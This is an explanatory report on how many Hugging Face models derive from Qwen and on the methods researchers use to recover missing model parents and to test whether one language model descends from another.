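Many people never download the original version of a model. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes trying a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 250 GB. Willison instead used two quantized copies from Unsloth, which take up 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB.

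Developers leave much of the GGUF conversion to others. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54. 华尔街见闻 reports that the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of models rose by 21.5%. Some of that increase could come from better labelling rather than more conversions, because the figure counts only repositories that declare the library.

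A repackaged copy of a model has little effect on a count if people only run it, but more if they train it further. If a developer fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names that copy as the parent, a count of direct children will include the copy under Qwen and the fine-tune under Unsloth.

Unsloth has enough derivatives for this to affect the totals. It was the third-largest source in August, with fewer derivatives than Google's 82,506 and, if the ranking treated all of Meta's models as one source, at least about 57,000. If half of these came from Qwen, reassigning that half would add between 29,000 and 41,000 to Qwen's 151,448.

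Unsloth doesn't appear in the undated table, although the organisation in twentieth place has only 3,010 derivatives. Whoever made the table must have either excluded Unsloth or credited its derivatives to the original developers. Hugging Face's own counts can therefore differ in how repackagers are handled, and a small change between two counts may reflect that difference.

### Qwen's share: 5% or 69%

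In August 2026, Qwen's 151,448 derivatives made up 5.1% of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share of new derivatives in February 2026 at 69%. These figures can both be right because the first is a share of all models on the site, while the second counts only new derivatives.

The 5.1% is a share of everything on the site, including original models, speech and image models, abandoned experiments and the many models without a recorded parent. Some of the models without a recorded parent are undeclared Qwen derivatives, so the real share is higher.

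Lambert and Brand count far fewer models. They keep a list of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, and leave out image generators, embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting) and other models that don't generate text. A model counts as a derivative only if it meets three conditions:

- Its `base_model` tag names a model on the list.
- It has more than five downloads over its lifetime.
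- It is not a copy for local use in a format such as GGUF or MLX, a format for Apple computers.

They then calculate what share of each month's new derivatives comes from each developer's models. They exclude the local copies because these are especially common for small, popular models and would inflate the count of fine-tunes. The download threshold removes many uploads that nobody has used, though some spam remains.

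In the invented family with 19 descendants, this method would count at most 10. It would skip the 5 GGUF copies and the 4 second-generation fine-tunes, whose parent is a community model that is presumably not on the list. If 3 of the 10 direct children had five downloads or fewer, the count would fall to 7. A fine-tune of an Unsloth copy probably drops out of both Qwen's count and the total, because the Unsloth copy is presumably not on the list either.

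By a rough calculation, Qwen's 69% is a share of at most an eighth of the models added to the site. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in February 2026, or 5,040 to 5,880 over the month. Even if all of them met Lambert and Brand's conditions, a 69% share would put the total for all developers at no more than about 8,500. The site as a whole gained about 70,000 models in an average four-week period that year.

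Other denominators give results in between. Wei and colleagues recorded about 653,000 derivatives of all kinds in early February. Qwen had about 18% of them (114,000 to 119,000), an estimate made by counting back from August at the reported rate. In the undated table, Qwen has exactly half of the derivatives of five developers known for language models: Qwen, Google, Meta (the "meta" row), Mistral and DeepSeek. The table includes derivatives from earlier years, when developers preferred other bases, which probably explains most of the remaining gap between 50% and 69%.

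Lambert and Brand's monthly shares show how often that preference has changed. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023, soon after it released Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Qwen had 1% in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after it released Llama 3.1. Qwen began to gain on Meta with Qwen 2.5 that September and has had at least 40% since May 2025. By February 2026, Meta had fallen to 11%, and all European developers together, including Mistral, had 4%.

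Qwen led other families in new derivatives before it led in total derivatives. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen was the most popular base in June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* dates Qwen's lead in total derivatives to mid-2025.

The 69% may also be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and a new release gives people a reason to make new derivatives. Llama and Gemma each kept about 10% over the preceding year, despite few new releases. Chinese developers together had 70% in February, nearly all of it from Qwen, with about one percentage point from DeepSeek and the others.

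### Large American models built on Chinese ones

American organisations released open-weight models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026, and most of these were adaptations of Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's August report. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that the adaptations include fine-tunes, quantized copies, format conversions and versions for particular hardware.

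That list is broad. For example, a company that converts a Chinese model to run well on its own chips publishes a new repository, but the model is hardly new. Nvidia and AMD, which both make AI chips, each published over 200 new models across all sizes in 2026, more than any other companies. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model above 100 billion parameters in those seven months. The finding shows that American companies distribute and support Chinese models on a large scale, but not how many of them trained those models further, because the summary has no breakdown by type of adaptation.

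American developers also released few original models of this size. The August report lists Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. In five of the seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while each month's largest Chinese release had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. A company that wanted to adapt a very large open-weight model therefore had mostly Chinese ones to choose from.

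Licences may have made the choice easier. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 59% had the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use and modification. Of the American models in that size range, only 29% had either licence, 41% had custom terms, and 30% had no clearly stated licence.

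## Filling in parents that nobody recorded

The totals for Qwen and its rivals leave out every derivative whose uploader never named a parent. Laufer and colleagues suggested looking for the missing parents in configuration files and weights, and researchers have tried both.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, first measured gaps in documentation across more than 800,000 Hugging Face models. About 36% had no model card. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to check the other cards, and about a third of those contained nothing useful about origins. The informative cards often named only the original base and left out the models in between. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models.

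*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models specified a parent. It proposes a Model Atlas, a graph of all public models and the derivations that connect them. Missing links distort estimates of a model's influence, because for half of the models with recorded children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself.

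The atlas paper puts the share of models without a card at over 50% in one place and over 60% in another. Both figures look too high, since Laufer and colleagues found a card for about 67% of models. The 60% probably comes from the 2024 study, where it includes models with uninformative cards as well as those with none.

Horwitz and colleagues argue that requiring Hugging Face uploaders to name a parent would do nothing for the millions of models already online, and they doubt that uploaders would comply.

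### Building a family tree from weights

The 2024 study introduced an algorithm called MoTHer (for "Model Tree Heritage") that needs only the models' weights. It first sorts models into families by comparing their weights, which works because unrelated models have very different weights even if they share an architecture. Within each family, it then determines which models descend from which.

To do this, MoTHer measures how far apart two models are. It takes the Euclidean distance between their matching weight matrices in each layer and averages over the L layers:

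d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between two models. For LoRA fine-tunes, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the difference between the models' weight matrices, because LoRA adds to each matrix it changes a product BA of rank at most r.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights are far more extreme than the rest:

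k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight in its layer. The algorithm sums the results over all layers. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises while a model trains on broad data and falls while it specialises in a narrow task, so a fine-tune should have a lower score than its parent.

In an invented family of four models, A is the base, B and C are fine-tunes of A, and D is a fine-tune of B, but nobody has recorded these relationships.

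| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to D | Kurtosis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 4 | – | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | – | 8 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 8 | – | 5 |

Each possible link from a parent to a child has a value equal to the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if the supposed parent has the lower score. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance. The average in this family is 4 (counting each model's distance to itself as zero), so the penalty is 1.2.

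Every model except the root must have exactly one parent, and MoTHer looks for the set of links with the lowest total score, called a minimum directed spanning tree. The lowest-scoring parent for C is A, at 6, and for D it is B, at 2. But the lowest-scoring parent for B is D, at 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, and two models can't be each other's parent.

The algorithm treats such a loop as a single unit and finds the way into it from outside that gives the lowest total. A link from A to B, with D below B, adds 4 + 2 = 6. A link from A to D, with B below D, adds 5 + 3.2 = 8.2. MoTHer therefore makes A the parent of B and B the parent of D, which is correct. The whole tree totals 12, and a tree with any other root would total at least 13.2.

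Without the penalty, the same three links would cost 12 whichever model was the root. MoTHer uses the distances to choose the links and the kurtosis scores to choose their direction, so a wrong score can swap parent and child. If B had a score of 10, MoTHer would make B the root and A its child.

### Tests on models with known parents

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew every parent. Each of the four main test sets has five families that share an architecture but have unrelated bases. A family consists of a base, 4 children and 16 grandchildren. A predicted link counts as correct only if it connects the right two models and identifies the right one as the parent.

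| Test set | Models | Correct links |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tunes with different ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA fine-tunes with the same rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tunes | 105 | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tunes mixed | 105 | 83% or 90% |
| One family with a different architecture (ResNet) | 21 | 100% |
| One family with five levels | 121 | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 | 5 | all but one |

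The paper gives two figures for the mixed set. The 90% is more plausible, because each of the five families in it scored 90%.

MoTHer also works well on pruned or quantized models. Removing 90% of the weights in another set of full fine-tunes lowered MoTHer's accuracy only from 89% to 85%. Quantizing half of the models to 16 or 8 bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

These scores depend on information that somebody sorting unknown uploads wouldn't always have. The researchers gave MoTHer the number of families and specified whether each model had trained on broad or narrow data, which decides the direction of the penalty. For the Stable Diffusion models, they reversed the usual direction because each version was more general than the last.

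### Rules for real repositories

MoTHer did much worse on model families from Hugging Face than on earlier test sets. When Horwitz and colleagues tried it for their atlas on the relatives of two language models and an image generator, it found between 19% and 51% of the links. Real repositories contain many exact copies, quantized copies and series of checkpoints from one project, which the earlier test sets mostly lacked.

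The atlas method still compares weights, but it replaces kurtosis with upload dates and adds rules for these common patterns:

- **Copies:** If two models have identical weights, the later one gets the same parent as the earlier one and no children.
- **Quantized models:** These get no children either. Among the models with recorded relations, 99.41% of quantized ones had none.
- **Dates:** A parent must be older than its child, which was true of 99.73% of recorded pairs.
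- **Series and variants:** Successive saves from one training run should form a chain, while variants trained from one parent with different settings should all be attached to that parent.
- **Merges:** If the model card lists the parents, the method uses them and predicts nothing.

Distance alone is often not enough to tell a chain of models from a group of variants. Two variants trained on the same data with slightly different settings can be closer to each other than to their parent, since both moved in nearly the same direction. The method therefore uses a model's five nearest neighbours. If those nearest in weights are also nearest in time, it assumes a chain and links the model to the closest earlier neighbour. Otherwise, it links the model to the oldest neighbour.

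To save time, the method compares only 100 randomly chosen neurons per model. It can then arrange thousands of models in seconds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B family | Llama-3.2-1B family | Stable Diffusion 2 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Everything attached to the most popular parent | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Atlas rules | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |

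How much each rule helps depends on the model family. Without the rule for quantized models, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 36.6% on the Llama family but hardly changed on the Stable Diffusion family, because image models have few quantized copies. Removing the rule for exact copies raised accuracy on the Stable Diffusion family to 88.8%.

The test families were smaller than real ones because the researchers kept at most three childless models per parent to limit downloads. This makes guessing a parent look harder than it is. On the real Hub, a popular base can have thousands of fine-tunes, so attaching every model to the most popular parent would probably score much better than 15% to 37%, which would shrink the atlas rules' lead.

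The method was scored against `base_model` tags, the same source whose gaps it is supposed to fill. If a tag is wrong, the method is marked wrong for finding the true parent. The researchers noticed errors in related metadata, including models wrongly labelled as quantized. More seriously, the test covers only models with recorded relations. People who leave the tag blank may be more likely to upload odd copies or unfinished experiments, and the method's accuracy on those is unknown.

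The date rule can't order models from before March 2022, which all have the same creation date. It also fails if somebody deletes a parent and uploads it again later, because the new copy has a later date than its children.

### Reading the configuration file

Comparing weights requires downloading them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) presents SemFin, a method that uses only a model's tags and its `config.json`, a small file that tells software how to build the network. SemFin records which settings the file contains, but not their values.

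This works because derivatives change the list of settings in typical ways. A derivative keeps 98.2% of its parent's settings on average, but a quantized copy usually gains quantization settings, and a fine-tuned classifier often gains one called `problem_type`. Many derivatives lose settings for text generation, such as `temperature`. SemFin encodes the presence or absence of 408 settings and tags as a list of numbers, and a set of decision trees uses the list to predict the missing metadata.

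SemFin restores five fields, none of which is the parent. It can predict that a model is a fine-tune, but not which model it was fine-tuned from. The researchers took the parents from the `base_model` tag and from a line in the configuration file, `_name_or_path`, which software often fills in with the name of the starting model.

One of these sources had an entry for 93.5% of the 317,133 language models in the study. Many entries were unusable, such as `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. Removing all the unusable entries left about 142,000 parent–child pairs, enough to cover at most 45% of the models. An entry can also be wrong, such as when a developer copies the file from a sibling model and doesn't update it.

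Ajibode and colleagues compared SemFin with two methods from the atlas paper that copy the most common value from a model's relatives. They tested all three on 16,579 models with complete metadata.

| Field | Copied from nearest relatives | Copied from siblings | SemFin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 75.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Licence | 67.6% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| Type of derivation | 56.0% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
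| Architecture | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Software library | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.5% |

Copying from nearest relatives gave an answer for 92.5% of models and copying from siblings for 83.4%, and the figures for both methods cover only those models. SemFin always gives an answer. Its lead is largest for the type of derivation, which siblings often don't share. For architecture and software library, which rarely change between parent and child, copying works just as well.

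SemFin's accuracy in predicting the type of derivation partly reflects how the researchers made their labels. They searched configuration files, tags and model names for keywords such as "4bit" or "chat", then trained SemFin on some of the same files and tags. They removed words that exactly matched a label but kept longer ones that contained it, so SemFin could still use "text-generation-inference" to predict the task "text-generation". The researchers say the scores measure how well SemFin recovers declared patterns, not necessarily true lineage. A predicted licence is only a guess at what the uploader would have chosen and is not permission to use the model.

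SemFin's sample leaves out most of the Hub. The researchers began with a list of 1,048,575 models from January 2025. This is exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel sheet, so the list may have been cut off. They dropped 533,095 models without a task tag, then about 196,000 without an accessible configuration file, and finally a few thousand that weren't language models, which left 30% of the list.

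Ajibode and colleagues argue that the excluded models matter little because few people download them. Models with a task tag averaged 2,168 downloads, and those without one averaged 168. This is a good reason to exclude them from a study of popular models, but not from a count of derivatives.

The configuration requirement also removes most adapters, which usually come with `adapter_config.json` instead of `config.json`. Only 1.5% of the models whose derivation type the researchers could label were adapters or similar, compared with 41% of the derivatives that Wei and colleagues counted on the whole site a year later. The requirement also removed almost all image models, leaving 366 of 71,427.

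The same limits apply to the reconstructed lineages. Filling in missing derivation types raised the number of traceable lineages from 31,795 to 131,788. The share consisting only of fine-tuning rose from 39% to 57%, and the share consisting only of quantization fell from 29% to 15%. People who quantize a model seem to label it more reliably than people who fine-tune one. But the 57% describes language models with a configuration file, and a sample with more adapters would give a different result.

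### Paying people to find the parent

Annotators labelled 2,875 models for Longpre and colleagues. Each model had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. Together they made up about 0.15% of the models on the Hub but 49.6% of all downloads.

The annotators earned $25 an hour and followed detailed instructions. Besides derivations, they recorded each model's size, languages, architecture, training methods and data sources. The researchers regularly reviewed the work and aimed for an accuracy of at least 90%. This target covers all the fields together, so the accuracy for derivations alone could be higher or lower.

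Human annotation works well for studying downloads, because very few models receive half of them. It would be far too slow for counting repositories. At five minutes per model, annotating the roughly 2,500 models that the Hub gained each day in 2026 would take 26 people working full time.

A person can also use evidence that an algorithm for comparing weights ignores, such as a technical report or a launch announcement. But if a developer has kept the parent secret, reading more documents won't reveal it, though comparing weights might.

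### Merges, repeated quantization and missing parents

Merges are difficult because most methods look for only one parent. MoTHer builds a tree, in which a model can't have two parents. The atlas graph allows several parents but takes them from the model card, so a merge with an empty card gets at most one predicted parent. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merge in their lineages.

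Horwitz and colleagues tried to identify both parents of merged models in a small experiment. They averaged the weights of three image models in pairs, fine-tuned the results, and compared them with fine-tunes of the original three. They found the right parents every time. In one case, the cosine similarities were 0.976 and 0.192 with the two true parents and about zero with the third model.

This was much easier than a typical case because the three image models were unrelated. People normally merge fine-tunes of one base, which have nearly identical weights, so all the candidate parents would look almost equally close.

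Repeated quantization causes a similar problem. If a model has an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy, the 4-bit copy will be close to both the original and the 8-bit copy, whichever it was made from. MoTHer's tests covered only one round of quantization and no 4-bit copies.

The atlas method assigns no children to quantized models. This fits 99.41% of them, but the exceptions could matter a great deal because a few of Unsloth's quantized builds can have thousands of children between them. The method would attach all of these children to some other model, perhaps the original base. That would be good enough for counting Qwen's descendants, but the direct parent would be wrong.

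Recovery also fails when the parent isn't available. Of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had been deleted. Deleting one of them, Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references. The researchers had to restore it to the graph by hand, and could do so only because its children still had tags with its name.

If the children have no tags, an algorithm can link them only to models that it has. Without A in the invented family, MoTHer would make B the root and attach C to it, although B and C are siblings. The result would look like a normal family tree. A company's unreleased model would cause the same error. The problem may be partly fixable for some deleted bases, because another study from the same group recovered a base model's weights from a few of its LoRA fine-tunes.

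### What a model's relatives predict

If recorded parents were mostly wrong, they would be little help in predicting how a model performs. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested whether they help. The team collected results for up to 2,934 Hugging Face models on about 21,000 problems from six benchmarks and tried to predict which problems each model would solve.

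Their method gives each model u a list of numbers mᵤ and each problem i a list xᵢ. The predicted chance that the model solves the problem is σ(mᵤ · xᵢ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A computer adjusts the lists until they fit the known results. To include lineage, the researchers add a penalty:

½ Σ Aᵤᵥ ‖mᵤ − mᵥ‖²

Aᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the two models derives from the other and 0 if not. The penalty makes each parent's list and its child's list more similar, so results for a well-tested parent also improve the predictions for an untested child.

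Using lineage raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points compared with earlier methods. The main comparison method already used each model's size and architecture, with separate categories for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, for instance. The gain therefore suggests that knowing a model's particular relatives helps even when one already knows its general family. The researchers also report that ten known answers per model were enough for predictions almost as good as those from full test results.

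Horwitz and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler method. In a family of 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They predicted each score by averaging the known scores of the model's five nearest relatives that had one. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, versus 8.5 for a baseline that ignored lineage, and their correlation with the real scores was 0.885.

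## Testing whether one model descends from another

Methods that fill in missing parents choose the most likely candidate from a collection of models. An audit or a licence dispute usually concerns only two models, and mistakes do more harm. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out that a false match can lead a company to take legal action or to retrain a model it could have kept. If a test misses a real match, a faulty model may stay in use.

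A provenance test for two models measures how unusual their resemblance would be if they were unrelated, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Many tests report a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would resemble each other at least this much. The chance that two models are related also depends on how common related pairs are, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that chance is 99%.

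### Ranking a model against reordered copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from separate sets of random weights. Under this narrow definition of "unrelated", two such models are independent even if their developers used the same training data, and a distilled student with its own random start is independent of its teacher. A fine-tune isn't independent of its base, and two fine-tunes of one base aren't independent of each other.

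The test makes use of a network's hidden units, which compute intermediate values inside each layer. Their order is arbitrary. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units:

output = 3σ(2x) + 1σ(5x)

Here σ is a fixed function. Swapping the two units gives 1σ(5x) + 3σ(2x), which has the same value. Swapping units in a real network means reordering the rows of the matrices that lead into them and, in the same way, the columns of the matrix that leads out. The model's answers stay the same.

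Starting weights are random and ordinary training treats all positions alike, so the finished model's units were equally likely to end up in any order. A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order, so unit 700 in the child is a slightly changed version of unit 700 in the parent. An independently trained model should match the parent's actual order no better than a shuffled one.

To test models A and B, Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between their weights. They then shuffle A's hidden units at random, measure again, and repeat this T times. Ignoring ties, the p-value is

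p = (1 + number of shuffled copies closer to B than A is) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffled copies, there are 100 versions of A, including the original. If the models are independent, each version is equally likely to be the closest to B. The original then has a 1 in 100 chance of being closer to B than all 99 copies, so p = 0.01. If four copies were closer than the original, p would be 5/100 = 0.05.

This p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, and it doesn't depend on trusting whoever made B. It does assume that A's training treated all positions alike, which would be false if, for example, each unit's learning rate depended on its position.

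With 99 copies, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in A with its most similar partner in B, using every unit once. If B is a fine-tune of A, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely. With ten units, the chance that all ten pair this way is then 1 in 3,628,800. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all layers, so its p-values can be extremely small.

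### What the independence test found

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were not. The test with 99 shuffled copies gave every related pair the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. The faster version gave them all p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number standard computer arithmetic can handle. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

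Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did.

The researchers also compared three larger models with Llama 2 70B. The p-value for Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Llama 3.1 70B (p = 0.57) and Palmyra-Fin-70B (p = 0.54) showed no sign of descent from Llama 2. Mistral's chief executive had already confirmed the Miqu leak, so the test added evidence about a known case.

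### Detecting a disguised copy

Anyone who knows about the reordering test can defeat it by shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works exactly as before, but its units no longer line up with the parent's.

Simple comparisons of weights fail for the same reason. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that shuffling the hidden units of public derivatives removed more than 93% of their measured weight similarity to the base. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the similarity fell by 0.993 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The paper's own score changed by less than 0.0000001, because it uses matrix products that don't depend on the order of the units.

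Zhu and colleagues take another approach. In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, known as the gate and the up projection. The layer computes

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G is the gate matrix, U is the up projection, D leads out of the layer, and ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit. Someone who shuffles the rows of G must shuffle the rows of U in the same way, or the wrong values get multiplied together.

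The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by how their gates respond to sample text and once by how their up projections respond. Suppose someone copies a model and shuffles four of its units into the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Both pairings should recover that order, so they agree with each other despite the shuffling. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

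This version scored all 69 related pairs below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, but there is no proof that they are p-values. A sample of 141 can show that about 1% of unrelated pairs score below 0.01, but not how often they score below one in a billion, so the tiny scores shouldn't be taken literally as probabilities.

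The researchers also tried to defeat the test. In Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, they replaced each of the 32 feed-forward blocks, which contain these hidden units, one at a time. Each new block was twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate the old one. The highest score for any replaced block was about 10⁻²⁶, so the test still linked each altered model to Llama 2. They did not try replacing all the blocks at once, which a determined copier could do.

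One check for false matches compared two models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points during training, the disguise-resistant test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last would count as a match under the common 5% threshold, which is one reason to require stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

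### Finding reused parts

Because the disguise-resistant test can compare individual blocks, it also works on two models of different sizes. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2 3B by pruning, or removing parts of, Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which blocks of the larger model had probably supplied those of the smaller one. The hidden units that Meta kept appeared to come from throughout each block, not just from the first 8,192 of its 14,336 units.

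A model can also take only some of its weights from another model. The faster reordering test compared the first block of StripedHyena-Nous-7B with Mistral 7B and gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one attention matrix, but 0.52 and 0.72 for the gate and up projections. The two models therefore probably share some weights but not others, which a single yes-or-no answer for the whole model would not show.

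Adding layers creates a similar problem. Solar-10.7B uses weights from Mistral 7B but has 48 layers instead of 32. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of activity inside networks, uses Solar as a test case for what it calls weight repackaging. It also reports that its method recognised related models after their weights were shuffled and rescaled.

### Comparing answers

All these tests need both models' weights. If a company offers a model only through an API, an outsider has to work with its answers. Nikolić and colleagues send the same short, unfinished sentences to the suspect model and a possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. For T prompts, the similarity is

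μ = (number of prompts with matching next tokens) / T

Even unrelated models often agree, so the method also compares the suspect with several control models that aren't its ancestors. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the possible parent than with each control, and it tightens the significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

The evaluation used two sets of models from Hugging Face. Set A had 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 derivatives. Set B had 531 smaller models, including 57 bases and 383 derivatives. The tester had to find a model's parent among all the bases. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of real parent–child pairs that the test found.

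| Prompts per model | Precision, set A | Recall, set A | Precision, set B | Recall, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts improved recall but slightly lowered precision. With enough prompts, the test starts to detect weak similarities that have causes other than shared descent, such as similar training data. The test was about as accurate with 500 prompts chosen because the bases disagree on them as with 3,000 random prompts.

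The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% on set A and below 10% on set B, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two independent programming models may agree far more with each other than with a general chatbot, so a tester without other programming models as controls could mistake this similarity for descent.

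In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same measure to compare Pythia-1.4B, a research model from EleutherAI, with other models.

| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Relation | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune for chat | derivative | 82% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | independent | 80% |
| A fine-tune on software documentation | derivative | 77% |
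| Phi-2, the most similar control | independent | 65% |

The "deduped" model came from a separate training run on nearly the same data, with duplicates removed. It agreed with Pythia-1.4B more closely than one real fine-tune did. Its p-value against the controls was about 0.00001, which would normally count as strong evidence of descent. Adding more Pythia models to the controls would raise the baseline and could prevent this false positive, but it could also make the test miss real derivatives.

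Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, but a company that knew about it could alter some of its model's answers. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only the suspected model's text responses, makes the same assumption. It allows for differences in how a company sets up the model, which can change the answers without changing the weights.

### Traces of training order

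Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a suspect model's predictions reflect the order of the original model's training data. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so models trained separately on similar data shouldn't share the same order. If the suspect model predicts the original's later training texts better than its earlier ones, it probably inherited this pattern from the original.

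The tester samples n training texts and records the probability the suspect model assigns to each. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester divides each probability by the one an independent reference model assigns to the same text. The test statistic is the rank correlation ρ between these adjusted probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order.

These correlations are usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Its p-value comes from

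t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 texts give a t of about 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to count as evidence. A million texts give a t of about 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tunes of Pythia models and 12 models from the OLMo family, which is also fully open. The p-values were 10⁻⁸ or less for all but four of the Pythia fine-tunes and below 10⁻⁴ for all the OLMo models. The test missed two of those four fine-tunes completely, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.64.

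These two and a third hard case had become much worse at predicting the original training text. The researchers argue that such models escape detection only by losing a lot of quality. That may not be true for every purpose, since one of them was a finance model whose developers may not have cared how well it predicted general text.

The test also found an error in the documentation of a widely used base model, Pythia-2.8B-deduped, which is labeled as trained on the version of the data without duplicates. The p-value was 0.91 for that version's training order, but about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the version with duplicates. Its developers therefore probably trained it on the wrong data or uploaded the wrong model, and any researcher who used it to study the effect of removing duplicates may have compared two models trained on the same data.

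The main limitation is that the tester needs some of the original training data and its order. Outsiders have these for Pythia and OLMo, but for most commercial models only the developer does. A developer could still disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check a claim of descent.

Access to the suspected derivative is less of a problem. Most of the experiments used exact token probabilities, which some APIs don't provide. When the researchers estimated each probability from a single generated token, the test still gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. By their estimate, a test through a commercial API would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

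The task is much harder if the tester has only text that the suspect model has already produced, such as social media posts. One method counts short phrases in the text that also occur in the training data and checks whether more of them come from late in training. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with 1.28 million. A second method needs only a few hundred tokens, but the tester must retrain several copies of the original model on the last part of its data in a different order.

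### Further training, merging and quantization

Further training weakens the evidence of descent surprisingly slowly. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Zhu and colleagues still found a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

The traces of training order fade faster. Kuditipudi and colleagues found them in an OLMo model after it was trained on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. In a later OLMo model, after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, and the test needed four times as much text. Both models' further training used the same kind of data in a new order. Training on very different data might erase more of the traces.

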